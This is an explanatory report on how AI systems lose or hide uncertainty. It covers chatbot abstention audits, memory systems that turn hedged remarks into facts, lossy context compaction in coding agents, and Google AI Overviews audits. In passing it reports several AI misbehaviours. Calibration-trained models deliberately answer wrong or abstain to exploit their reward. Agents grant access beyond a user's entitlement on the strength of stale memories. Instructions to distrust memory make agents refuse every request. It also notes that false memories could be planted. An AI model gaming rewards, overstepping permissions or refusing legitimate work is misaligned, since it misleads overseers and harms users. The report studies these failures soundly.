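| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% |

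From August 2024 to August 2025, the chatbots gave more correct replies and more false ones, like the model that had to answer all 100 questions. The replies that took a position also became less reliable, as the share repeating the false claim rose from 26% to 35%.

NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate" hides this change because it counts both non-responses and false claims as failures. By that measure, the chatbots improved from 49% to 35% over the year. A developer trying to lower the fail rate would have an incentive to make the chatbot guess, as Kalai and colleagues found with benchmarks.

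NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they would once have declined. That is plausible, but Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts, so the two effects are hard to separate. The false claims also differ from one audit to the next, and the share of replies that repeated them rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025 alone. Comparing two single months therefore gives weak evidence of a trend in accuracy, though the fall in non-responses is more consistent.

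Not all non-responses are abstentions, either. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts both "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" and "I cannot provide an answer to this question" as non-responses, though the second might be a refusal to discuss a sensitive subject. The 31% non-response rate in 2024 therefore overstates how often chatbots admitted that they did not know.

More recent audits give less information about chatbots declining to answer. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the rate of false claims above 28%, but its public summary gives no rate for non-responses. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 30 questions in July 2026. The chatbots corrected the false claims about three quarters of the time, while some searches in the test produced no AI summary.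 NPR sorted the chatbots' replies into debunked, muddled and failed. Under its rules, a plain "I don't know" would count as a complete failure, because it neither challenges the claim nor reaches the right conclusion.

One reply in that test contained an admission of doubt that a user could easily miss. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI treated an invented magazine report as real. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

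Results on general factual questions suggest that models differ widely in how readily they abstain. The blog Live in the Future lists spring 2026 "hallucination rates" from the AA-Omniscience test of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These must be percentages of the questions each model did not answer correctly, since GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of all questions correctly. On that reading, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 of every 100 questions and abstained on only about six.

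### The cost of too many abstentions

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues in the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that the proposal from Kalai and colleagues would push products too far in that direction. According to the summary of Xing's argument in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, users might soon give up on ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. Xing adds that working out whether to answer takes more computing than guessing, so companies have a financial reason to let models guess.

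The claim about users is a prediction, and whether it holds probably depends on the product. Someone looking for film recommendations loses little from a bad answer, so a low confidence threshold for answering makes sense there, but it would be dangerous for questions about drug doses. Xing's objection is strongest against a single cautious setting for everyone, whereas Kalai and colleagues propose that models adapt to the threshold stated in their instructions.

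Many abstentions are unnecessary. *CalibraRL* examined questions that a model had answered with "I don't know" and found that the model sometimes answered them correctly on other attempts. Joren and colleagues found that models were right in 35% to 62% of cases where the retrieved text was insufficient, partly because they had already learned the answer and partly because some questions were easy to guess. A product that abstained whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would lose all of those correct answers.

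Training can make unnecessary abstention worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examined rewards meant to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. With some of them, a model could get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose. One way to do this is to abstain and report zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated if an abstention counts as a wrong answer. In the experiments, abstention generally rose as accuracy fell, which the researchers take as a sign that models were exploiting the reward this way.

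Joren and colleagues propose having a separate component decide whether to give the model's answer. The component uses the model's own confidence and a label for whether the retrieved text is sufficient to predict whether the answer is wrong, and withholds the answer if the risk is above a chosen limit. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. A developer can change the limit without retraining the model, and can store the withheld answer with its risk score so that a later component can distinguish a guess from a high-confidence answer.

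## Stored memories and compressed context

A product can store a doubtful answer with its risk score, but an assistant that remembers past conversations usually keeps a much shorter note. Suppose a user says in March, "I think the museum opens at eleven now," and the assistant stores "The museum opens at 11:00." When the user plans a visit in June, the model reads only that note, which doesn't show that the user was unsure or that the time came from the user, not the museum.

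### Why products compress conversations

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long inputs also cost more to process, and a model may use them less well even when they fit, a problem that *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls context rot. Products therefore shorten what the model reads. In memory consolidation, a model rewrites a conversation into short facts that an assistant can look up later. In context compaction, a summary replaces the history of an unfinished task, and the model continues from the summary.

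Developers tune memory systems to store few tokens, run quickly and retrieve the right fact. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that all three goals reward deleting words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, sources and dates. For example, "The museum opens at 11:00" is shorter than the user's original remark and answers a question about opening hours just as directly.

A test of search quality is unlikely to catch the missing hedge. Many memory systems search by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) measured sentence similarity in one such system, where 1 means identical. The statement that an employee called Alice had admin access scored 0.90 against an equally confident paraphrase and 0.91 against a version with "probably". The lists still contained the hedge, because a simple classifier could separate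 hedged from unhedged statements perfectly, but the search gave it little weight.

Losses also depend on what the system compresses. In a set of stored memories that *Explicit, Not Longer* cites, 55% of those based on conversational hearsay no longer showed how well founded the claim was, compared with 7% of those based on business email. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that the memory systems Mem0 and MemU stored fewer and less informative facts as conversations grew longer.

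### A passing remark that becomes a fact

Kwon studied what happens when an agent acts on such memories. Two products, Mem0 and LangMem, used a model to extract facts from conversations, while a control stored every message word for word. An agent then read the stored memory and decided whether to grant Alice's requests for access, deny them or pass them to someone else. Kwon chose Alice's true access level, so each decision had a known right answer. In most of the experiments, Kwon tested five models as the agent.

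One experiment involved no deception. Early in a conversation, someone correctly mentions that Alice has become an admin. The conversation moves on to other subjects, and Alice later goes back to being a viewer, the lowest level. Kwon built four conversations like this and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide four access requests after each one.

When the conversation included the change, both products updated their memories and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a plain fact in all four cases. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 (75%) with LangMem. Kwon reports that the agent granted every request above Alice's real level, so the remaining requests are not evidence of caution.

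Kwon writes that the stored facts showed no trace of their age, but one Mem0 entry read "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". The agent therefore had some evidence that the information might be old, but acted on it anyway.

In a separate test, Kwon gave each system passing remarks about Alice's promotion. By Kwon's count, both products rewrote them as established facts every time, and the control never did. The test mainly shows that the products dropped the source, because Kwon counted a remark as rewritten if the stored version lacked words such as "said" or "noted", and the control always kept a label showing that a user had written the message. The remarks that Kwon lists also contain no hedge, such as "probably", for the products to remove.

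A smaller test used twelve invented people to examine how a third product, Zep, handles hedges. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned "rumor has it" claims into plain facts in 11 cases. It also kept the original messages, so a product could check them. Someone could exploit these weaknesses by planting a false memory.

To see how much the wording mattered, Kwon skipped the memory products and gave the agents the same false claim in different forms. This table shows the share of requests they wrongly granted:

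| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figures are identical because every model granted whatever an admin could do, so they reflect the mix of requests. "Probably" made all five models more careful, while "reportedly" made almost no difference. Kwon read Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for 19 grants based on "reportedly" and found that 18 described the claim as unverified, though the model still granted access. The explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never included this caveat.

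More capable models may do better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted an average of 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay, compared with 54% for GPT-4o mini.

### What restored correct decisions

The simplest remedy Kwon tried was a label beside the stored claim, stating that nobody had verified it. This cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the memory was correct, however, the label led Claude Haiku 4.5 to pass on 74% of the requests it could have decided. The label resembles the "never verified" wording in the table, which worked for every model, so small differences in phrasing seem to matter a lot. Kwon suggests that a model can ignore a label attached to a confident claim more easily than it can ignore doubt expressed in the claim itself.

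A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped every wrong grant, but it also stopped every correct one. The instruction gave the agents no way to tell a good memory from a bad one, and they passed on all requests even when the memory was right.

Changing how the memory was written worked better. Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge, source or sign of when something happened, and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of requests passed on rose from 35% to 70%. Confident statements stayed confident, and the agent acted on them normally. The extracting model still removed some hedges.

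Giving the models a second source was the only remedy that restored correct decisions throughout. When three of the models could compare the memory with a staff directory, they denied requests Alice was not entitled to make and granted the legitimate ones. Kwon made the directory accurate in every case, so the result does not show what happens when both sources are out of date.

Keeping the evidence behind a conclusion can also help. In an earlier paper, *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Kwon found that a memory containing a wrong conclusion without its source could be worse than an empty one, because models repeated the conclusion confidently instead of abstaining. Storing the source in the same amount of space let the models work out the right answer after a correction, if the source was short and easy to identify.

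All of Kwon's scenarios were small and built by hand, so the percentages don't estimate how often real assistants make these mistakes. The results are more useful as evidence of how the failure works. Three of the five main models date from 2024, and the experiment on outdated information used only one model and four conversations.

### Memories that gain authority

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied the loss of source information on a larger scale. An assistant could store "The user lives in Seattle" whether it learned this from the user or from a document, although only the user's own statement should let it change their profile. The paper calls this authority collapse, because the stored claim appears to permit uses that its source did not.

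The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations from 50 customer-service histories. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from somewhere else and the user never confirmed it. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and LangMem, with seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception was GPT-5.5 with one of the Mem0 instruction sets, because it stored none of the unconfirmed claims.

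On average, the systems omitted 74% of unconfirmed claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored only 8.2% with their limits intact. About two thirds of the claims that survived had gained authority. A low error rate could be misleading when a system omitted most claims. GPT-5.5 gave too much authority to only 5.2% of unconfirmed claims, but it kept just 11.2% of them.

When the researchers made the systems keep the claim, the share of claims given too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. The share fell to 9.9% when they added an instruction to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty, and whether the user had agreed. The instruction barely changed how many claims were kept. Like Kwon's revised prompt, it greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

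The researchers then gave agents a stored claim and a task that depended on it. In half the cases the claim's source permitted the action, and in the other half it did not:

| What the agent received | Carried out forbidden action | Carried out permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim and a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
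| Claim and an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in words and an authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Agents given only the claim carried out forbidden actions about as often as permitted ones. A general warning that memories might be unreliable suppressed both equally, much as Kwon's "do not trust" instruction did. The label made agents more selective because it distinguished one claim from another.

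These labels were correct by design, but a model could also predict them. In a complete system built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted labels reduced forbidden actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while permitted actions went from 139 to 140. The labels could not recover claims the system had never stored, which is one reason so many permitted actions still failed.

A claim's authority is also different from its reliability. In the benchmark, a claim from a tool has less authority than a claim from the user, but a museum's website is probably more reliable than a visitor's memory of its hours. A product would need to store the source itself to judge both authority and reliability.

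### Facts that sound permanent

A memory can lose a sign of doubt even when the original statement contains no hedge. "I am working at Corvida" suggests the job may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" sounds more settled. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems preserve this difference. Its benchmark, LAPSE, uses pairs of invented statements that differ only in verb form and cover eight kinds of fact, including jobs, lodgings and vehicles.

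In the main test, three models wrote notes about 381 usable pairs. In 210 of them, the model changed "is working" to "works", or made an equivalent change, while leaving the settled version alone, and the reverse never happened. The rate ranged from 52 of 125 pairs for GLM-5.2 to 87 of 128 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eight other models showed the same one-way pattern.

Released memory products made the same change. With DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the notes, Mem0 removed the temporary form from 49 of 128 statements, Graphiti from 47 of 95 and Letta from 62 of 90. Mem0 was no better at keeping explicit phrases. In two further sets of 128 notes, it deleted "at the moment" from 104 in one set and "for now" from 91 in the other. Most of those notes kept only a date, which shows how old a fact is but not whether the user expected it to last.

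Panthi and colleagues also tested whether the verb form affected what a later model did. The model received a dated note and a request, and could either use the stored fact or ask the user to confirm it first. When the notes were eight months old, GLM-5.2 used 64% of "works" notes and 40% of "is working" notes without asking. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, which used 46% and 39% of one-month-old notes. Kimi K2.6 showed the opposite pattern, using 58% of "works" notes and 66% of "is working" notes. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about every note that was at least a month old, regardless of the verb form.

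Instructing models to preserve tense eliminated the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna but made two other models worse. Storing the user's words alongside a short version of the fact was more promising. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote ordinary notes, it changed 99 of 120 temporary statements, and GLM-5.2 then treated temporary and settled facts almost alike. When the notes included the user's words, GLM-5.2 acted only on the settled version in 113 pairs and only on the temporary one in 18.

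Extra fields can also mislead models. Graphiti has a field for the date when a fact stops being valid, and the researchers showed it to models as "valid until: not set" when it was empty. The models then judged temporary facts more likely to still be true, even though an empty field meant only that Graphiti had no end date.

The loss of evidence is well established, but its practical harm is not. The study used artificial English sentences and counted how often models acted without asking, not how often they were wrong to do so. Memory systems may also change the verb simply because notes about people are usually written in the present tense.

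### Compressed context in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, can fill a context window within a single task. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of the sessions it examined (18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude). Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Each new summary may draw on an earlier one, so errors can build up, as they did when models repeatedly paraphrased X-ray reports.

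The most direct evidence about lost uncertainty comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, they replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long, then let the agent continue. The agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks with summaries from 12 models. The highest completion rate, with summaries from Claude Opus 5, was 68.5%.

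The researchers then found that the summary presented an unresolved hypothesis as settled in 57% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46% of those where it ran out of permitted steps. This error may not have caused all of these failures, since agents acted on an unverified hypothesis only about 5 percentage points more often when the summary contained it. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the errors, and people reviewed only some of its labels.

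A summary can also add doubt. In one search task, the agent needed an article with seven authors and had ruled out a candidate because it had eight. All 12 summaries recorded the mismatch, but eight of them did not rule the candidate out. The agent ran out of steps after five of those eight, often because it kept checking the rejected article. It succeeded after all four of the others. Checking only whether each fact survived would have missed this difference.

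Summaries also contain claims that the history doesn't support. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 sets of compaction instructions and found that 21 called for decisions or next steps, which require the summarising model to interpret the task. In one agent's summaries, at most 3.4% of the exact identifiers lacked support in earlier results, compared with 67.7% of the unfinished tasks. Once the history is gone, the agent can't tell observed results from the summarising model's guesses.

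In one example, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to sending the film list, so the agent sent every title, including some the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the agent took a wrong action that followed a particular entry in the summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in earlier results. They did not report how often successful runs also followed unsupported entries, so these figures don't measure how risky such an entry is.

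Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often compaction lost instructions, using 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. It dropped 6.2% of those describing what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a program's design by reading its files, but a request not to change something may exist only in the conversation. The same is probably true of a remark such as "I haven't tested this with an empty file", although the study did not count expressions of doubt.

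Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping an average of only 17% of the instructions the researchers had inserted. They made many of their conversations by joining unrelated ones, and most of the models were small, which may explain the difference. They then tried extracting the instructions separately and attaching them to the finished summary, and this preserved more than 90% of them. A product might protect unresolved questions in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

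Another option is to check the summary before deleting the history. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of several coding agents and found that only Gemini CLI did this. Min and Chen built a check that removes entries with no source in the earlier results, and it raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. But their check tests whether an entry contains information from a source, not whether it sounds as certain as the source, so a test result that "may" point to a bug could still enter the summary as a confirmed bug.

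## Search answers merged from several sources

A search engine may write one answer from several web pages that disagree or carry different caveats, whereas a coding agent summarizes a single history. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, are probably the most widely read answers of this kind. Google put their audience at more than 2 billion people in 2025 (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). Several audits of these overviews have mostly counted claims that the cited pages do not support, rather than cases where an overview dropped a doubt that the pages expressed.

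### From several pages to one text

Before AI Overviews, Google often put a featured snippet, a short passage copied from one page, at the top of its results. Copying preserves the wording of the passage but can leave out a qualifier just outside it. Suppose the museum's website reads, "The museum opens at ten on public holidays. This year's hours are provisional." A snippet containing only the first sentence quotes the museum accurately but makes provisional hours look settled. Anyone who opens the page will find the missing sentence next to the quoted one. An AI Overview is harder to check this way because its wording may not appear on any page.

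According to Google's description of the process, summarised by Xu and colleagues, Google first decides whether to show an overview. It shows one when it expects the summary to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the summary's quality. It does not show one for sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics. Google does not publish the thresholds.

An overview that barely met the confidence threshold looks the same as one that met it easily. When a search shows no overview, it is also hard to tell why, since confidence can be low, the topic can be sensitive or a summary can be unnecessary. In seven searches, Xu and colleagues found the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in the page's code, where users could not see it.

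Researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 to find out when overviews appear. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate was 84.3% for searches beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who". People are therefore especially likely to get a merged answer when they ask for an explanation, and sources can differ more on an explanation than on a name or a date.

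A custom version of Google's Gemini model writes the overview from pages the search system retrieves, and adds links to them. The overviews in the audit cited a median of eight pages. On average, 29.8% of the websites an overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

Disagreement between sources can be lost at any point in this process. Suppose a museum's website gives an opening time of ten, a tourist board gives eleven, and a local newspaper reports that the museum has not confirmed its holiday hours. The search system might never retrieve the newspaper's page, or might retrieve it but pass on only a paragraph that doesn't mention the hours. Even if the model reads all three accounts, it might still write "The museum opens at ten," the same sentence the reader would get if the newspaper's report had been lost earlier.

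Repeating a search can reveal some of this variation. Xu and colleagues often sent the same search on different days. When both attempts produced an overview, the two cited exactly the same pages in 0.24% of pairs and had identical wording in 0.06%. Some of this variation is harmless, because trending topics change from day to day and two differently worded overviews can make the same claims. But disagreement between repeated answers is one of the better signs of a model's uncertainty, and someone who searches only once can't see it.

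### The arithmetic of merging

A merged answer usually contains several claims, and the whole is less likely to be right than any one of them. Suppose an overview gives the museum's opening time, ticket price and last admission, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

But claims often share a source, so they may be right or wrong together. The three claims have a 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 chance of being wrong. If no two errors occur together, the chance of at least one error is 0.6, which leaves a 0.4 chance that everything is correct. If the errors overlap as much as possible, something is wrong only when the weakest claim is wrong, and the chance that everything is correct rises to 0.7. The true figure lies between 0.4 and 0.7. If a product averaged the three claims' chances of being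 correct and displayed the result, 0.8, as its confidence in the whole answer, that figure would be too high even with maximum overlap.

The same effect is visible in real overviews. Xu and colleagues split each overview into separate claims, about 13 on average, and found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Only 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, so most contained at least one unsupported claim. If every overview had 13 claims and each claim's support were independent of the others, about 22% would be fully supported. The actual share was higher partly because some overviews were shorter and probably also because unsupported claims cluster together.

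Agreement between sources can raise confidence instead. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely at the outset, and two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. Both will be right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

If one source copied the other, they would agree whether or not the answer was right, so the copy adds no evidence and the chance stays at 80%. A product may not know whether copying took place:

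| The two sources | Chance that an answer they give is right |
|---|---|
| Agree independently | 94% |
| Agree, with a 50% chance that one copied the other | 86% |
| Agree because one copied the other | 80% |
| Disagree | 50% |

The merged answer could be "The museum is open on Monday" in any of these cases. With more sources, the range of possible certainty widens. If eight independent sources of this quality agreed, the answer would be more than 99.99% certain, but eight copies of one page would still leave it at 80%. Readers can't tell how certain the answer is from the number of links in an overview, because the links may support different claims and don't show where each page got its information.

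### Why the confident draft wins

A product can also lose a model's uncertainty without rewriting any sentences, if it drafts several answers and a second model picks the best. Suppose the sources conflict, so the first model hedges in 80% of its drafts. If the product always uses the first draft, users will see a hedge 80% of the time. If it instead generates five independent drafts and the second model always picks an unhedged one when there is one, users will see a hedge only when all five drafts contain one, which is about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

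Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether model judges do mark down hedges. They started with answers to factual questions that people had already graded, and used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I'm not sure". The additions did not change whether an answer was right. Five models then graded the answers with a correct one supplied for reference. In a second test, the judges had to choose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. This table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers in the first test and chose the right response in the second:

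| Judge | Accepted, no hedge | Accepted, hedged | Chose right, no hedges | Chose right, only right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |

When grading answers one at a time, GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more willing to accept a hedged answer. When choosing between two responses, every judge did worse if only the right one was hedged, and Llama 3 8B picked the wrong one more than half the time. Hedging barely affected people. Those who graded 100 hedged answers were right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for those who graded plain versions.

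The same bias can influence which model a developer chooses. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who relied on this judge would then have picked the weaker model because its answers sounded more certain.

Lee and colleagues added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges carried no information about correctness. In a real product, hedged drafts may be wrong more often, and a judge that marked them down would sometimes choose the better answer. The user would still not see that the other drafts expressed doubt. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected by hedging, so current models may do better. Google's description of AI Overviews, as Xu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention choosing between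 drafts, so these results may not apply to that product.

### What the audits count

Xu and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to check 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews against the pages that each overview cited. The model gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited pages directly support the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
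| Vague | They support it only in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | They conflict with one another | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | They contradict the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | They do not mention the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that the audit counts as unsupported. The label "omitted" means that a claim is in the overview but missing from the cited pages. For example, one overview included the claim that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, which appeared in none of its cited pages. The audit has no label for the reverse case, where the overview leaves out a caveat that the cited pages contain.

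The audit would also miss most lost hedges. If a page says the museum "may" open at ten and the overview says it does, the closest labels are Clear and Vague, and both count as supported. Under its instructions, Grok must check that each number belongs to the right person or thing, but it doesn't have to compare how certain the two texts sound. A separate instruction for splitting overviews into claims excludes speculative statements, so an overview's own hedged sentences may never be checked.

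One of the audit's examples shows how doubt can disappear from a claim that counts as supported. An overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at around 10:30 p.m., but the cited pages gave no end time for that year. One page gave 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of about three and a half hours. The overview had presented an estimate based on earlier ceremonies as part of the 2026 schedule, and the audit labelled the claim Vague.

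The Ambiguous label comes closest to measuring hidden disagreement. For example, an overview called *Good Grief* Dan Levy's 2024 feature directorial debut, although one cited page dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024. The 1.4% covers only conflicts among the pages an overview cited. If the search system had not retrieved the page with the 2023 date, the claim could have counted as Clear.

The Incorrect label covers plainer errors. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. This error did not involve lost uncertainty, because the source was clear.

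Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 Grok labels, but the 11.0% share of unsupported claims may still be too high. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every affected claim, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Unsupported claims can also be true. For example, weather forecasts and school closures had often changed before the researchers collected the cited pages, which made accurate claims look wrong.

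Overviews did much worse on harder medical questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. After correcting for the checking program's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%), compared with 94.8% for health claims in the spring audit.

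This difference does not show that overviews got worse over the summer. The HealthBench questions were longer and more complex than trending searches, and the spring figure came from at most 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages linked to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the pages linked to that statement contained this instruction. Here the model added unsupported advice, which is different from removing a doubt.

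The doctors' criteria come closer to measuring false confidence, because they cover hedging where the evidence is uncertain. One group of HealthBench questions tests how a model responds under uncertainty. For 625 of these questions, the doctors named at least one inaccurate or harmful statement to avoid, and 27.5% of the overviews contained one, compared with 22.2% across all groups. But the published figures do not separate false confidence from wrong facts. The rate was even higher, 35.4%, for questions that tested whether answers had enough depth, so uncertainty was not the only difficulty.

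Overviews earned 21.6% of the available points for completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs that the doctors expected. An overview loses points for a missing caveat, but the doctors wrote their criteria for the questions, not for the pages that Google later cited, so the score doesn't measure whether the sources included that caveat. Comparing how certain each claim sounds in the overview and in its source, as *From 'May' to 'Is'* did for research abstracts, would show whether caveats were lost.

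Citations were also a poor sign of an overview's medical quality. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Among overviews with citations, the share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the score (0.01). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it cites, or that the system may find citations after writing the answer, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

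### Health advice and hidden warnings

Newspaper investigations have found individual overviews that gave dangerous advice. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reports that Google wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), another overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Both claims are wrong, and adding "may" would only have made them sound less certain.

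*Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) describes "bogus information about liver function tests" that experts called dangerous. The summary may have given a wrong normal range, which would be a plain error, or it may have lost a qualification by giving everyone a range that was correct only for some patients. Google removed some of its health summaries after the investigation.

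Google replied that the vast majority of overviews were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". An incomplete screenshot can cut off a caveat, so the reply would matter if the complaint were about missing qualifications, but it is a weaker answer to advice that was wrong in itself. Google also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Even if that is true, snippets have the advantage that a reader can find the quoted passage and read the sentences around it.

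Google's AI Overviews and featured snippets don't often include medical warnings. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy, and found medical safeguards in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. Some of the source pages may not have contained any warnings, so these percentages don't measure how many were lost.

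Gregory's February 2026 Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that users saw no disclaimer when an overview first gave them medical advice. Google's warning appeared only after they clicked "Show more", so anyone who read only the opening lines missed this signal of uncertainty.

Google says its overviews tell people when they need to seek expert advice or verify the information. The HealthBench results partly support this. Of 413 overviews for questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% directed the person to care with appropriate urgency. But the researchers captured the full text of each overview, so their figure does not show how much of that advice was visible at first. Google shortens long overviews by default, and Xu and colleagues had to make their program click "Show more" to collect the rest. Someone who doesn't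 click it can therefore miss advice to see a doctor.

A notice on every health overview that AI answers may contain mistakes wouldn't help readers tell the pancreatic cancer advice from a correct answer. A general warning about stored memories has the same limit. A specific note, such as "doctors disagree about this" or "this range applies only to adults", would give readers evidence about a particular claim.

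### The Munich judgment

A German court has considered whether a search company can leave readers to check an overview for themselves. Two Munich publishers sought an injunction against Google after overviews linked them to fraud and subscription traps. Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of what they asked for in a judgment dated 28 May. Google must not repeat the false claims and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

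Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly, according to Connor (2026), *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The judges rejected both arguments. They treated the overview as Google's own content because it evaluated the search results and combined them in new words, and they found no indication in it that it might be unreliable. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists two further reasons: the overviews contained claims found in none of the sources, and people harmed by such claims would have no legal remedy if overviews were treated like ordinary search results.

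The main fault was a merging error, in which the overviews combined information about the publishers with information about other, genuinely dubious companies and invented connections between them. Hedging would not have solved the problem. For one of the publishers, the court's order also forbids Google to claim that there are "indications" of fraud, which is weaker than an accusation but still suggests wrongdoing.

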